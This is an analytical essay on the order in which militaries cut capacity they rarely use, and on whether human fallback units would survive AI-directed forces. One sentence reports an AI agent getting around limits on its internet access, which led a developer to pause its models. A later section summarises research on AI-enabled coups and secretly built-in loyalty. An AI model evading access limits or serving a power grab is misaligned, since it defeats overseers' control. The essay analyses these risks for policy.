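After the Cold War, General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, planned a smaller American force. According to the Congressional Research Service, he assumed that the Soviet threat had diminished and that the United States would have years of warning if it returned. On those assumptions, the services needed far less ammunition, and even officials who could see the value of every shell would have cut the stocks. Such cuts are therefore poor evidence that officials neglect capacity whose value they can't see.

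The slow response when the threat returned is better evidence. CSIS says American expectations began to change in 2014, when Russia invaded Crimea and the Donbas, but the need for larger stocks became clear and pressing only after the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A small ammunition stock causes no trouble in peacetime, so nothing forces officials to reconsider it. Honest disagreement about what Russia and China would do may explain part of the delay.

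Training is not always cut first. Running costs, which include training, had lower priority than new weapons in the 1970s but higher priority in the 1990s. In the 1970s, even a tank still in development had a contractor, a program office and an army that wanted it. In the 1990s, training had influential defenders among senior officers who remembered the hollow Army. In both decades, the favored accounts had supporters who would notice a cut and had the influence to oppose it.

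Budget cuts have spared current operations more consistently than capacity with no visible peacetime use. In 2013 the services met commanders' requests for forces overseas while units at home stopped training. In 1993 members of the House Armed Services Committee worried that the Army was paying for deployments with money it needed for readiness, and Representative John Murtha warned that the cost of operations abroad would make the military a hollow force by fiscal 1995. The Congressional Research Service judged that the widespread fears of the early 1990s did not come true, so the cost of deployments doesn't always hollow out a force.

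When money is short, a military tends to protect its current operations and the units and weapon programs that influential people would miss. It cuts what those units need to keep fighting, such as training, ammunition, spare parts and replacements. Which of these it cuts most depends on how officials have to count the savings and which shortage they remember from the last round of cuts. Some capabilities that a country hopes never to use, such as nuclear weapons, escape cuts because they have influential defenders.

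This rule describes the order of cuts, and a cut that follows it may still be wise. The rule would be false if services regularly cancelled ships or disbanded brigades to keep their ammunition stocks full.

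## Rarely used capabilities that escaped the cuts

Some forces have survived decades of tight budgets with little or no fighting to do. At least one, the horse cavalry, lasted longer than many people think it should have.

### Horse cavalry

In a widely cited 1958 article, the American military writer Edward Katzenbach examined how armies had defended their horse cavalry well into the twentieth century. He argued that military reform slows in peacetime, and he linked the defense of the cavalry to "the emotion-packed matter of prestige", as Searle recounts in *Reactionaries or Realists?* (2023). Searle studies the British cavalry between the world wars and draws on officers' memoirs, which contain a great deal about polo, hunting and service in India. Around 1900, an infantry officer who had ridden for years in India still had to go to riding school when he reached the army's staff college,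 because regulations required every staff officer to ride well.

The cavalry's long life fits the usual order of cuts better than it first seems to, because the cavalry had plenty to do in peacetime even as it became less useful in war. A missile in a bunker, by contrast, has little to do unless there is a war.

The cavalry's defenders also had a respectable argument. Major-General W. D. Bird conceded in 1920 that the horse would one day become obsolete, but he said that day had not come, and he pointed to the 1918 campaign in Palestine. He was partly right, since Soviet horsemen were still fighting in 1945. But officers could repeat this argument every year without ever saying when the horse would become obsolete.

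Historians disagree about how much harm the cavalry did. Robert Larson rejects the claim that traditionalists delayed the change from horses to tanks, and David French blames the delay on a lack of money. Searle argues that cavalry officers accepted the technology but bitterly resisted the abolition of the cavalry and the way of life that went with it. The army compromised by giving the cavalry vehicles. In Searle's view, this delayed a balanced armored force and sent Britain to war with too many light tanks with thin armor and weak guns. These explanations are compatible. A poor army tends to keep the horses it already has because tanks need new money, and loyalty to the regiments then affects who gets the tanks.

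Usefulness did not decide which mounted troops survived. Britain also had mounted infantry, who rode to the battlefield and fought on foot. Andrew Winrow, whose thesis Searle cites, found that they had been effective in colonial wars, but the army abolished them in 1913. American cavalrymen fought in much the same way, according to a passage from Katzenbach in the U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks*, and they kept their name and their horses into the 1940s. In *Beating a Dead Horse*, Zweibelson (2024) argues, with the cavalry saber as an example, that military institutions accept small improvements but avoid changes that would make them question their identity.

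### Nuclear forces

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet governments that have them say they deter attacks every day. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns wars that did not happen. But a navy can report whether it had a submarine on patrol, and Britain says it has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea continuously since 1969. The crews do much the same work in peacetime as they would just before a nuclear war, which is unusual for a force that never fights.

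This protection is expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American plans for nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. The United States has also cut its stockpile from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000, but it generally retired the weapons openly instead of keeping units without them.

Protection from cuts does not always extend to the forces that support the nuclear ones. In October 2010 the British government kept its missile submarines but cancelled the Nimrod MRA4, an aircraft that would have hunted for hostile submarines near them. In a 2013 parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 7th February 2013*, 2013), a member read out a 2007 official list of forces that might have to help protect the missile submarines. It included eight maritime reconnaissance aircraft, along with attack submarines, a destroyer and helicopters.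 The head of the armed forces had described such aircraft as one of five layers of protection.

The government judged that the other layers of protection for the submarines were enough. Retired airmen answered that helicopters could cover the waters near the submarines' Scottish base but not the distant patrol areas. Lord Browne, a former defense secretary, complained that supporters of renewing the submarines wanted "a gold-standard nuclear deterrent while under-investing in everything else". The details are secret, and none of this proves an enemy could have found a British submarine. But the government kept the visible part of the deterrent while taking a risk with a less visible part.

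Skills can fade inside the protected force too. In August 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing the warheads were real, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. In the same decade, the agency that maintains American warheads had trouble making Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish an older warhead. It had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the people who knew how had retired or left.

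### The National Guard

The National Guard has units in every state. Governors command them in peacetime and use them after floods, fires and storms, so even voters who have never thought about a war in Europe may have seen a Guard truck delivering water. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 50,000 Guard members helped on the Gulf Coast.

State governors are unusually effective lobbyists for the National Guard, and missiles stored in an Army depot have no comparable advocates. In early 2012 the Air Force proposed cutting about 5,100 positions from the Air National Guard, more than it planned to cut from its much larger active force. Nearly all the governors objected, and Congress blocked most of the plan and appointed a commission to study the question.

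Political support can also preserve the wrong units. In 1996 GAO reported that the Army's plans for two regional wars did not include the Guard's eight combat divisions, while the Army expected to be about 60,000 people short in its support units. The Army needed truck drivers and engineers more, and they would also have been more useful in a flood, though the Guard's supporters could reasonably call the divisions insurance against a bigger war. The Army agreed to convert some of the combat units.

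A governor who saves a unit may not be able to keep its equipment. By July 2005 the Army Guard had transferred so much to units going to Iraq and Afghanistan that units at home had only about 34% of their essential war equipment, according to GAO. When Katrina struck Louisiana the next month, the state's main combat brigade was in Iraq. Disaster work also exercises only some of a unit's skills. Soldiers who clear roads after a storm get better at driving, communications and first aid, but they don't rehearse an attack by a tank brigade, and the roundout brigades struggled with that kind of work in 1990.

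### Three Marine divisions and three air wings

American law requires the Marine Corps to include "not less than three combat divisions and three air wings". Congress set this minimum in 1952, after the Marines had nearly lost much of their force. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the 1st Marine Division had fewer than 8,000 of the roughly 22,000 people it needed for war, and the Corps had to fill it with reservists and men from other units.

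The law has held for more than 70 years. The Marines might have kept three divisions without it, because they also have admirers in Congress, a powerful veterans' network and regular work aboard ships and overseas. But the legal minimum makes it harder to remove a division quietly, since somebody would have to ask Congress to change the law.

The requirement sets no minimum for how many people or how much ammunition a division must have. The Corps could have met it in 1950 by creating a third division as empty as the 1st. The Army of the 1970s had no such law and still spread its soldiers over too many divisions, so a legal minimum number of divisions is not the only cause of empty units. But under a three-division minimum, a service that can afford to fill only two cannot legally disband the third, so it has to leave posts empty somewhere.

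Since 2020 the Marine Corps has given up all its tanks, most of its cannon batteries and three active infantry battalions to prepare for a different kind of war, in the Pacific. The change may prove wise. The cuts were lawful, and the legal floor had no effect on the decision because it protects the number of divisions but not what is in them.

In 2011 Congress required the Navy to keep at least ten carrier air wings, the groups of squadrons that fly from aircraft carriers, each with "a dedicated and fully staffed headquarters", according to the legislative notes on Justia. The staffing requirement covered the headquarters, which a hollow unit usually keeps. The Navy later asked to disband a wing to save money. In December 2016 Congress replaced the requirement with a temporary minimum of nine, and the following March the Navy disbanded Carrier Air Wing 14. That wing had last deployed in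 2011 and reportedly had no squadrons of its own left, so for several years the law may have preserved little more than its headquarters.

A legislature can also weaken a legal minimum by how it defines what counts toward it. The law requires the Navy to have at least 11 operational aircraft carriers, but it counts a carrier as operational while it is in the dockyard for scheduled maintenance. This is sensible, since every ship needs repairs, but the minimum of 11 doesn't show how many carriers could sail next month.

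### Finland's emergency stocks

Finland stores several months' supply of grain, fuel and medicines. It keeps quiet about the stocks for security reasons, and many Finns hardly knew they existed, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. That would normally make them easy for a finance minister to cut.

Finland funds its emergency stockpiles through a strategic stockpile fee, which the state collects together with energy taxes. The money goes into the National Emergency Supply Fund, which is outside the ordinary state budget. Until 2026 the fee was €0.00013 per kilowatt-hour of electricity and €0.0068 per liter of petrol, or about 0.5% of the retail price, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*. A household that used 5,000 kilowatt-hours and 1,000 liters of petrol in a year therefore paid about €7.45. The agency, which manages the fund, could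 pay for storage without competing with hospitals for money every year.

The fund's balance sheet is about €2 billion, most of it held in stockpiles. Separate funding is probably only part of the reason the stockpiles are so large. Finland has a long border with Russia and fought two wars against the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944, so it might have kept large stockpiles however it funded them.

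The separate money also shrank. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) reports that yearly revenue from the fee, adjusted for inflation, had almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covered the cost of stockpiling. The fee was a fixed sum per liter or kilowatt-hour, so it didn't rise with prices. If prices rise by 2% a year, a fixed fee loses about a third of its value in 20 years. If people also buy a quarter less of what it applies to, the revenue halves without any minister having to propose a cut. American military pay lost a fifth of its value in much the same way in the 1970s.

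The auditors also found that some agencies had set aside no money of their own for critical functions, so the fund had paid for projects, purchases and day-to-day expenses that were those agencies' responsibility. It had even covered the salaries of officials at the national cyber security center. These expenses may have been worthwhile, but they left less money for grain. The government had set goals for emergency supplies without saying what they would cost or which should come first if money ran short.

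In *NESA goals for the 2023 Government Programme* (2023), the National Emergency Supply Agency asked the next government to raise the fee and remove the mechanism that kept reducing its yield. Under a new law that took effect on 1 April 2026, the state collects the fee mainly on electricity and at a higher rate, according to the agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). Electricity should be a steadier base than fossil fuels, which Finland is trying to phase out.

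| Year | Revenue from the fee |
|---|---|
| 2024 | €38.3 million |
| 2026 (expected) | About €66 million |
| 2027 (expected) | About €92 million |

The figure for 2024 comes from slides by the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025), and the forecasts come from its *Funding* page. The law also moved the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, into the ordinary state budget. This leaves more of the fund for supplies, but the people who manage the stocks now have to compete for money with others funded from the state budget.

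### Seedcorn

Britain's older maritime patrol aircraft, the Nimrod MR2, left service in March 2010. Seven months later the government cancelled the replacement after spending more than £4 billion on it. The first of nine replacement aircraft was about a year from entering service, according to FlightGlobal's *UK left exposed by Nimrod cancellation*. For the first time in its history, the Royal Air Force had no specialist maritime patrol aircraft.

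Finding a submarine from the air takes a team, which drops floating sensors and has to work out from faint sounds where the submarine is heading before it gets away. The air force expected these skills to fade quickly, so under a scheme called Seedcorn it posted experienced people to the units that did this work in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where they flew in allied crews.

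The Ministry of Defence counted 5 British airmen and women on such duties with those four allies in April 2010, 38 in 2013 and 33 in 2016, according to figures published by Parallel Parliament. The count includes some ordinary exchange officers. Airbus, which hoped to sell Britain a new patrol aircraft, had warned that the skills would be unavailable after five years. By 2016 only three of the people counted had left the armed forces, so Britain kept the skills better than Airbus had expected.

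The scheme was cheap. *Harvesting the Rewards of Multinational Cooperation* (Paget, 2021) gives an early estimate of up to £2.4 million a year, while FlightGlobal reported £3.2 million for 2012. The higher figure looks more accurate, because the total had reached £14.1 million by June 2016, or a little over £3 million a year. At that rate, eight years of the scheme would have cost about £25 million, whereas Britain spent about £3 billion on the program for its new patrol aircraft, the American P-8 Poseidon.

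Some of the British crews flew more than 1,000 hours on the US Navy's P-8s. When Britain's own aircraft arrived in 2020, it already had people who could operate them, and one of the aircraft flew its first operational mission that August. Canada's P-8s are due to arrive in 2027, and by 2025 it was sending trainees to the Royal Air Force under the same name, according to Aurora Newspaper's *RAF, RCAF blend ‘right mix’ as P8 conversion courses continue* (2025). The trainees take a conversion course of about nine months, then join a British squadron to become ready for combat.

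Britain still went ten years without a patrol aircraft under Seedcorn. The government acknowledged that no combination of its other ships and aircraft could fully fill the gap, and the ministry's own studies identified a patrol aircraft as the solution, according to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Future Maritime Surveillance* (2012). Seedcorn's 33 people were also far too few for a full force. A P-8 normally has a crew of about nine, so they could have crewed three or four aircraft at once, with nobody left to teach or to fly the next shift. In January 2019 another 38 people had to start training in Florida. The scheme saved Britain from having to relearn the work from scratch, but only because four friendly countries had kept doing it.

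### Five protections and how they fail

The capabilities that lasted had at least one of five protections. Each is good at keeping a different part of a force.

| Protection | What it keeps best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A daily job | Practice in the daily work | Wartime skills that differ from the daily work still fade |
| A constituency | Units, bases and jobs | Supporters may save units that the war plans don't need |
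| Separate money | Stocks | Inflation erodes it, and other agencies spend it |
| A legal minimum | The number of units | The units can be empty, and the legislature can lower the number |
| A home for the skills | Experienced people | There are too few of them, or the host gives up the work too |

Britain cut the Nimrod in its 2010 defense review even though the aircraft had been in daily use. Its crews had searched for submarines, helped with rescues at sea and watched for terrorists. Julian Lindley-French, a professor who gave evidence to Parliament, said the new version could have played an important part in all seven of the review's military tasks. He blamed its loss on a "haggle" over the last weekend of the review, when each service defended what it saw as its core business. This fits the idea of organizational essence, but the aircraft was also very late, far over budget and aerodynamically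 troubled, so a government could sensibly have cancelled it even if the services had supported it.

Having a constituency seems to matter most, because the other protections depend on it. A legal minimum lasts only as long as enough legislators want to keep it, and a fixed fee keeps its value only if somebody persuades the government to raise it. Finland's stocks show that the constituency can be small. A specialized agency with 103 employees and a network of about 1,500 companies and organizations was enough, although the worsening threat also contributed. The drawback is that a constituency defends a capability it is attached to whether or not the country still needs it, as happened with the cavalry.

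Most of the capabilities listed here survived. Nobody has counted those that had the same protections and disappeared anyway, as the Nimrod and the tenth carrier air wing did. Counting them might show that some of the protections matter less than they appear to here.

A legislature that wanted full units could set a minimum for each division of, say, 90% of its wartime personnel, 60 days of ammunition and one exercise a year at a time the commander doesn't choose. An inspector could check all three requirements. But keeping three divisions at that standard costs much more than keeping three that exist mostly on paper, so the government would have a stronger reason to ask for an exemption in the first bad budget year.

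## Whether human fallback units would survive cheaper AI forces

A human fallback unit, the people a state keeps in case its AI-directed soldiers or police fail, would be a likely candidate for such an exemption. No country has one yet, because none has an automated force to back up.

The argument that these units would decay has five premises:

1. AI systems come to do the daily work of soldiers and police officers more cheaply than people can.
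2. The human units that a state keeps for emergencies then have little visible use.
3. Budgets remain contested.
4. Governments that are short of money cut or hollow out such capacity first.
5. They cannot rebuild it in the time that a sudden failure allows.

If all five premises are true, human units will survive only on paper unless something specially protects them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three. But they aren't independent, because the same progress that made machines cheaper than soldiers might also make governments rich enough to keep both.

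### What the machines would save

American military personnel have become much more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office's *defense and national security* page puts total military compensation in the 2025 budget request at $600 billion, including veterans' benefits. After inflation, that is 162% more than in 1980 and 151% more than in 1999, so nearly all the growth came after 1999. Replacing soldiers with machines wouldn't reduce what the government already owes veterans, but it would eventually reduce the number of new veterans.

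An army that automated only the fighting would save less than it might expect. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that an active infantry brigade of 4,560 people costs $580 million a year to run, in 2021 dollars. Supporting units and a share of overhead, such as recruiting and basic training, bring the total to 15,910 people and $2.92 billion. If machines replaced everyone in the brigade itself and cost nothing to run, the army would save about 20% of that total, plus whatever it no longer spent on recruiting and training those people. To save much more, it would also have to automate the work of truck drivers, mechanics and clerks.

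Existing drones also need a lot of people. The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed aircraft that a crew flies from the ground. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a squadron of 12 Reapers needs 1,020 people in total and costs $220 million a year, compared with 1,260 people and $270 million for 12 piloted F-16 fighters. The Reaper squadron saves just under a fifth on both measures, though the comparison is rough because the two aircraft do different jobs. An AI pilot would save more by replacing the crew on the ground, but people would still have to repair the aircraft.

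Mine clearance has followed the same pattern. The US Navy's unmanned boats needed hours of maintenance, and divers still attached explosives by hand. The evidence for police work is thinner. A drone can reach a scene before a patrol car, but an officer still has to make the arrest.

None of this shows what a mature automated force would cost. *CBO's Interactive Force Structure Tool*, an online calculator that the Congressional Budget Office updated in May 2025, leaves out unit types that aren't in the Pentagon's budget documents, so it gives no figure for an automated brigade. The claim that machines will be cheaper is a forecast, and it seems most plausible for watching borders and moving supplies and least plausible for work that involves restraining or calming people.

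### Work for people in an ordinary year

Human units might keep busy with other work, most obviously disaster relief, which the National Guard already does and voters notice. An infantry brigade is fairly well suited to this because it has several hundred wheeled vehicles and little heavy equipment. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the brigade's light weight is most useful when speed matters more than combat power, as in some humanitarian missions.

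A machine that can patrol a street can probably also deliver water to it. If automated forces take over relief work for the same reasons they took over patrols, human units will lose that job too. A government could reserve relief work for people, but leaving capable machines unused during a bad flood would be hard to defend.

Human units might also fill in whenever a government had to suspend its AI systems. Developers sometimes stop their models at short notice. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Those models weren't running an army or a police force, but if they had been, somebody would have had to take over their patrols.

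The more often the machines stopped, the more visible that work would be. If a city had to switch off its police machines for three days four times a year, human officers would police the city on 12 days a year, and residents would complain if there were too few of them. If engineers cut this to one three-day stoppage in ten years, many city councillors would serve a whole term without seeing one. By then the city would be more used to relying on the machines than ever, and public support for the human unit would be at its lowest.

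The unit would still be useful in the quiet years. A city with no alternative would hesitate to switch off machines that were behaving strangely, because that would leave it without police. Having human officers ready makes it easier to take a suspected fault seriously, but nobody outside the police department would see this benefit.

The human unit would also have to compete with a second automated force bought from a different company. That force would protect against one company's faulty update and might cost much less than thousands of salaries. It would not help if both systems had the same flaw, or if the government had to suspend all AI systems above a certain level of ability, but a finance minister might reasonably consider those cases too unlikely to justify a human unit.

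### Richer governments and more expensive soldiers

Budgets might stop being tight. In 2021 the Pentagon spent more than $400 billion on running its units, and an active infantry brigade, with all its support, took about 0.7% of that. If AI made the economy and the defense budget grow by 7% a year, both would nearly double in ten years. The brigade's share would then be about half as large, provided soldiers' pay rose only as fast as prices.

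Pay would probably rise faster than that for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. In its simplified model, AI takes over human tasks one after another, and wages rise at first but collapse before AI has taken over the last ones. Soldiers would then cost the most partway through the transition, while ministers were deciding which units to automate. Near the end they would cost the least and a government could easily fill a brigade, but it might already have closed its training schools. High unemployment helped American recruiting in the early 1980s, but the services still had the people and schools to train the recruits.

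Other programs also compete for extra money. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year estimate for American nuclear forces rose by $190 billion between 2023 and 2025, partly because it covered a later period. Running six active infantry brigades for ten years would cost roughly as much as that increase. An army whose rival was also getting richer would have good reason to spend its growing budget on more machines, because another human brigade would add less strength for the same money.

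A government that earns its revenue from AI may also feel less need to please the public. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares such governments with states funded by oil. It argues that a state that taxes mostly AI capital and few workers will lose its incentive to look after its citizens. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich and have used oil money to employ many of their citizens.

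An AI-rich state might do the same and keep thousands of people in uniform because they need jobs. Its human units would then have full rosters. But if the government mainly wanted to provide salaries, it would have little reason to pay for exercises or ammunition, and the units could run short of skills and stocks. Economic growth would make fallback units easier to afford, but it wouldn't by itself give the government a reason to keep them ready.

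### The people who are the main force today

Governments still rely on soldiers and police officers for everyday work, which weakens the claim that they would cut these units first. The US Army alone has about a million full-time and part-time soldiers, and armies usually protect the units that do their current work. Police unions bargain over jobs and conditions in many American cities. American soldiers cannot legally unionize, but they have the support of their families, veterans' groups and members of Congress whose districts contain their bases. A plan to replace all these soldiers and police officers within a few years would meet strong resistance.

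However, a government can shrink a force without dismissing anyone. If 10% of its members leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 35% will remain after ten years. Everyone who wants to stay keeps a salary and a pension. A union that mainly serves its current members might accept this, although it would have fewer members each year to oppose the next cut.

Congress also cut the authorized size of the Army and raised that of the Navy as American commitments in Iraq and Afghanistan diminished in the late 2010s and early 2020s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). During the occupation of Iraq, the Army converted some of its rarely deployed artillery and air defense units to jobs such as guarding supply convoys, the Congressional Budget Office reports. These changes were sensible responses to the work at hand, and a government that used machines for patrols could defend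 cuts to its human units in the same way.

Some human units might survive by adopting the machines. The British cavalry kept its regiments by exchanging horses for vehicles, and an infantry brigade could likewise keep its name, barracks and veterans' association while its members learned to supervise robots. The brigade would still have a constituency, but it could no longer replace the automated force because it would be part of that force. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a comparable future for culture, in which human art flourishes but has little influence on society. Regiments could similarly keep their members and ceremonies but have no role in a plan to keep order without machines.

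Closing a brigade outright also saves money slowly. The Congressional Budget Office warns that the army gets the full savings only if it also eliminates the brigade's support units and trims overhead, and that some overhead, such as running bases, can take years to cut. Leaving positions unfilled is simpler because a unit's cost falls almost in proportion to its headcount. A government that wants quick savings with little argument would therefore find a part-filled fallback brigade more attractive than no brigade.

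Armies usually fill understrength units by borrowing people from other units. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the Army often kept National Guard combat brigades at 80% to 90% of required strength. When it began sending many of them to Iraq in 2005, it filled the departing brigades with soldiers from others, which left the next brigades even shorter of people. This method would fail much sooner in a general breakdown of automated forces, because every human unit would be needed at the same time. Ten brigades at 80% strength contain enough people for eight full ones, but the army would have to empty the other two during the emergency to form them.

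The premise is therefore weak for the next few years, while people still do most of the work. It becomes much stronger once machines do most of it, because the remaining people will be the backup and fewer voters will have a relative among them.

### Hours of warning

An automated force could stop working in an afternoon, and neglected human units could not be rebuilt in time to replace it. Even the grounded American squadrons needed months to recover.

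The time a state has to field human replacements depends on the kind of failure. If the machines come back within two hours, no human unit will have had time to assemble, so keeping one would make no difference. If a government chooses to retire an AI system over the next three years, it can train people first. A fallback unit is useful when the machines will be gone for longer than the unit takes to respond and the state had no time to prepare.

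How quickly a part-time unit can respond depends on its mission. In 1990, the Guard's tank brigades needed months of training before they could go to war, but Guard units reach floods and storms much faster. Keeping order in a city whose police machines have failed is more like storm duty than a tank battle, so a part-time human unit might be quick enough to replace police officers but far too slow to replace a front-line army.

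A brigade that has to deploy at once also needs spare people. The Congressional Budget Office says that units need at least 10% more people than their required number to deploy at full strength, because some members will always be ill or about to leave. An active infantry brigade therefore needs about 5,000 people on its roster to be fairly sure of having 4,560 available to deploy.

The support units could be a harder problem, because most of the Army's support troops are reservists. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that supporting 30 full-time brigades entirely with full-time support units would require at least 148,000 more people and about $20 billion a year, or about 4,900 people and $670 million per brigade. A fallback brigade that couldn't wait for reservists would cost roughly that much extra.

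A human fallback unit would also need support staff who didn't depend on the machines. Supply and maintenance have close civilian equivalents, so an army may well automate them before it automates the infantry. If AI systems order the fuel, route the trucks and run the radio network, a failure in those systems could leave a well-trained human brigade stuck in its barracks, disabled by the same fault it was meant to guard against. To avoid this, a state would have to keep some human drivers, mechanics and dispatchers, who would be even less visible than the soldiers they supported and whose skills would also fade when machines did their work.

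### Human forces as a check on power

Writers on AI and concentrated power have a different reason to value human soldiers, which is that people can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate. A head of state could remove this obstacle by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The paper also warns of developers secretly building such loyalty into a system, and of a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

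Their main recommendations are about controlling the machines, such as having governments buy military AI from several suppliers and preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. These measures could work without any human units and are likely to be cheaper. They also address the problem directly, whereas a few human brigades might not be able to stop a large automated army. None of the main recommendations is a plan to fund keeping human units ready.

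*Gradual Disempowerment*, drawing on the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, argues that governments developed more responsive institutions partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that wanted a motivated army drawn from the general population, for instance, had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. The paper suggests that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments responsive. If machines did the work and the fighting, elections could continue while governments had less reason to serve their citizens.

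The paper treats money mostly as something governments need from the public. Its account of states does not cover which units a defense ministry would stop funding, or in what order. Neither work therefore tests the claim about budgets. The budget argument adds to both by showing how a human check on power could disappear without anyone plotting to remove it. A minister who left a few hundred posts empty each year to save money would have the same effect as one who did so for fear that soldiers might disobey, and would attract less attention.

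A small fallback force would restore little of the influence Tilly had in mind. A government that has to recruit a million soldiers depends on the goodwill of much of the population, but one that needs 5,000 can get them by paying well. The unit could still act as a limited check if the law gave it a specific job, such as guarding the switches that turn off the automated force. But that job would give the unit's commander a dangerous amount of power. A ruler might also want to keep the unit as protection against disloyal machines, or disband it because people can disobey.

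A modest force might be able to do much of the narrower job of keeping order during a breakdown. According to the paper, even basic functions like tax collection and public order depend mostly on voluntary compliance, with little coercion. Most people would presumably keep obeying traffic laws for several days after the police machines stopped working. Nobody knows how long this would last in a city used to constant automated policing.

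### What a brigade costs as insurance

A fallback brigade is a form of insurance. It pays for itself if the average yearly damage it prevents is greater than its yearly cost. If the brigade costs C a year and would prevent damage of L whenever the automated force failed badly, it breaks even when the yearly probability of such a failure is C divided by L.

The costs are Congressional Budget Office figures in 2021 dollars. Nobody has measured the losses, so the three loss figures in the table are assumptions. For scale, Hurricane Katrina did roughly $125 billion of damage.

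| | Active infantry brigade | National Guard infantry brigade |
|---|---|---|
| People in the brigade | 4,560 | 3,990 |
| People including support and overhead | 15,910 | 12,380 |
| Cost per year, including support and overhead | $2.92 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Break-even probability if it prevents $10 billion of damage | 29% a year | 7.8% a year |
| Break-even probability if it prevents $100 billion | 2.9% a year | 0.78% a year |
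| Break-even probability if it prevents $1 trillion | 0.29% a year | 0.078% a year |

When a failure would cost an extra $100 billion without the brigade, the active brigade is worth keeping if such failures happen more than about once in 34 years, and the Guard brigade if they happen more than about once in 128 years. Armored brigades cost a little more, at $3.16 billion a year for an active one and $0.91 billion for a Guard one, but tanks would be of little use in most such emergencies.

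The table is based on the assumption that the two brigades would prevent the same amount of damage, which is unlikely. The Guard brigade costs about 27% as much as the active one, so it is the better buy if it would prevent more than 27% as much damage. It probably would in a breakdown that lasted for weeks, but it might not if looting or an enemy attack did most of the harm on the first day, before part-time soldiers could leave their jobs and collect their equipment.

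The costs could also be too high or too low. If the army would keep the support units and overhead anyway, closing the active brigade would save only its own $580 million, and the break-even probability for $100 billion would fall to about 0.6%. But the figures leave out weapons purchases, which together with construction take up about 40% of the Pentagon's ordinary budget. Adding a proportional share would raise the active brigade's cost to nearly $4.9 billion a year. A fallback unit would probably need less, because it could use older equipment, and a vehicle that works without AI software would be an advantage.

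One brigade couldn't replace a national force. Running all 21 of the Guard's infantry brigades would cost about $16.4 billion a year. If they would prevent $1 trillion of damage in a failure, they would pay for themselves at a failure probability of about 1.6% a year. The Guard also helps after disasters, so it would be fair to subtract the value of that work from the cost before calculating the break-even probability.

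Hollow units are harder to justify by this calculation. Suppose a Guard brigade is filled to 70% and costs 70% as much, or about $550 million, but its missing people and poor training mean it prevents only $40 billion of damage instead of $100 billion. Its break-even probability is almost 1.4%, compared with 0.78% for the full brigade. At any failure rate between those two figures, only the full brigade is worth its cost.

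Even a worthwhile brigade would usually look like a waste of money. If the chance of a serious failure is 1% a year, a defense minister who serves for four years has a 96% chance of never needing the brigade, and there is an 82% chance that nobody will need it for 20 years. A minister who cut it would save money and probably never have to explain the decision.

Low cost may not protect a human fallback unit. In the Congressional Budget Office's online calculator, a $5 billion cut to the yearly defense budget might remove a few Guard brigades but no active ones, because the calculator spreads the cut across the whole force and removes only whole units. This result is partly due to rounding, but a minister looking for a small saving faces a similar choice and can close a cheap brigade without cutting more than the budget requires.

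### Which protections would fit

The capabilities that escaped earlier cuts had a daily job, a constituency, separate funding, a legal minimum, or skills that were kept up elsewhere. A human fallback unit could have most of these, but some would suit it much better than others.

Daily work would mainly help human units keep their skills, and a government could create that work for them. A city could divide itself into 30 districts and have human officers police a different one each day with its machines switched off. Each district would then test the changeover from machines to humans about 12 times a year, and the officers would do real police work on every shift. Residents would also see the officers regularly. But a unit large enough for one district could cover only a thirtieth of the city if the machines failed everywhere. Part-time reservists who took turns in the unit would have to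 cover the rest, and they would get less practice.

This works less well for soldiers. An army can't switch off its defenses on a dangerous border for a day to give people practice, so its fallback units would have to rely on exercises, which are among the easiest things to cancel.

The National Guard is the most promising source of political support for fallback units, since governors have stopped cuts to it before. Attaching the units to the Guard would give them local political defenders, lower running costs and some work after disasters. But they would also share a familiar problem with the Guard, since a governor may care more about keeping an armory open than about whether the people in it can police a city without machines.

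Congress can already set minimum personnel numbers. Each year it authorizes an end strength for each service, meaning the number of people serving on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. Congress also periodically sets a minimum, which may be the same as the authorized number or lower (Congressional Research Service, 2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Active Component (AC)/Reserve Component (RC) Force Mix*, Congress similarly controls the balance between full-time and part-time soldiers by authorizing a separate number for each. It could therefore authorize a separate number for fallback units.

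A troop count on one day of the year is a weak guarantee, however. It doesn't show whether the troops are trained or serve in the units that need them. Congress can also lower the required number when recruits are scarce. For fiscal year 2024, the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended fewer active troops than the Pentagon had requested because it saw no use in "legislating unreachable end strength numbers", the Congressional Research Service reports. A law can't produce recruits, so a minimum for fallback units would also be hard to meet if few young people wanted to join a force that rarely had anything to do.

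A legislature could strengthen a minimum by tying it to something officials want. For example, it could allow an automated police force to operate only if the human unit had successfully taken over without notice in the previous 90 days. The people who depended on the machines would then have a reason to keep the human unit in good condition. They would also have a reason to make the test easy, so an inspector from outside the police would have to run it.

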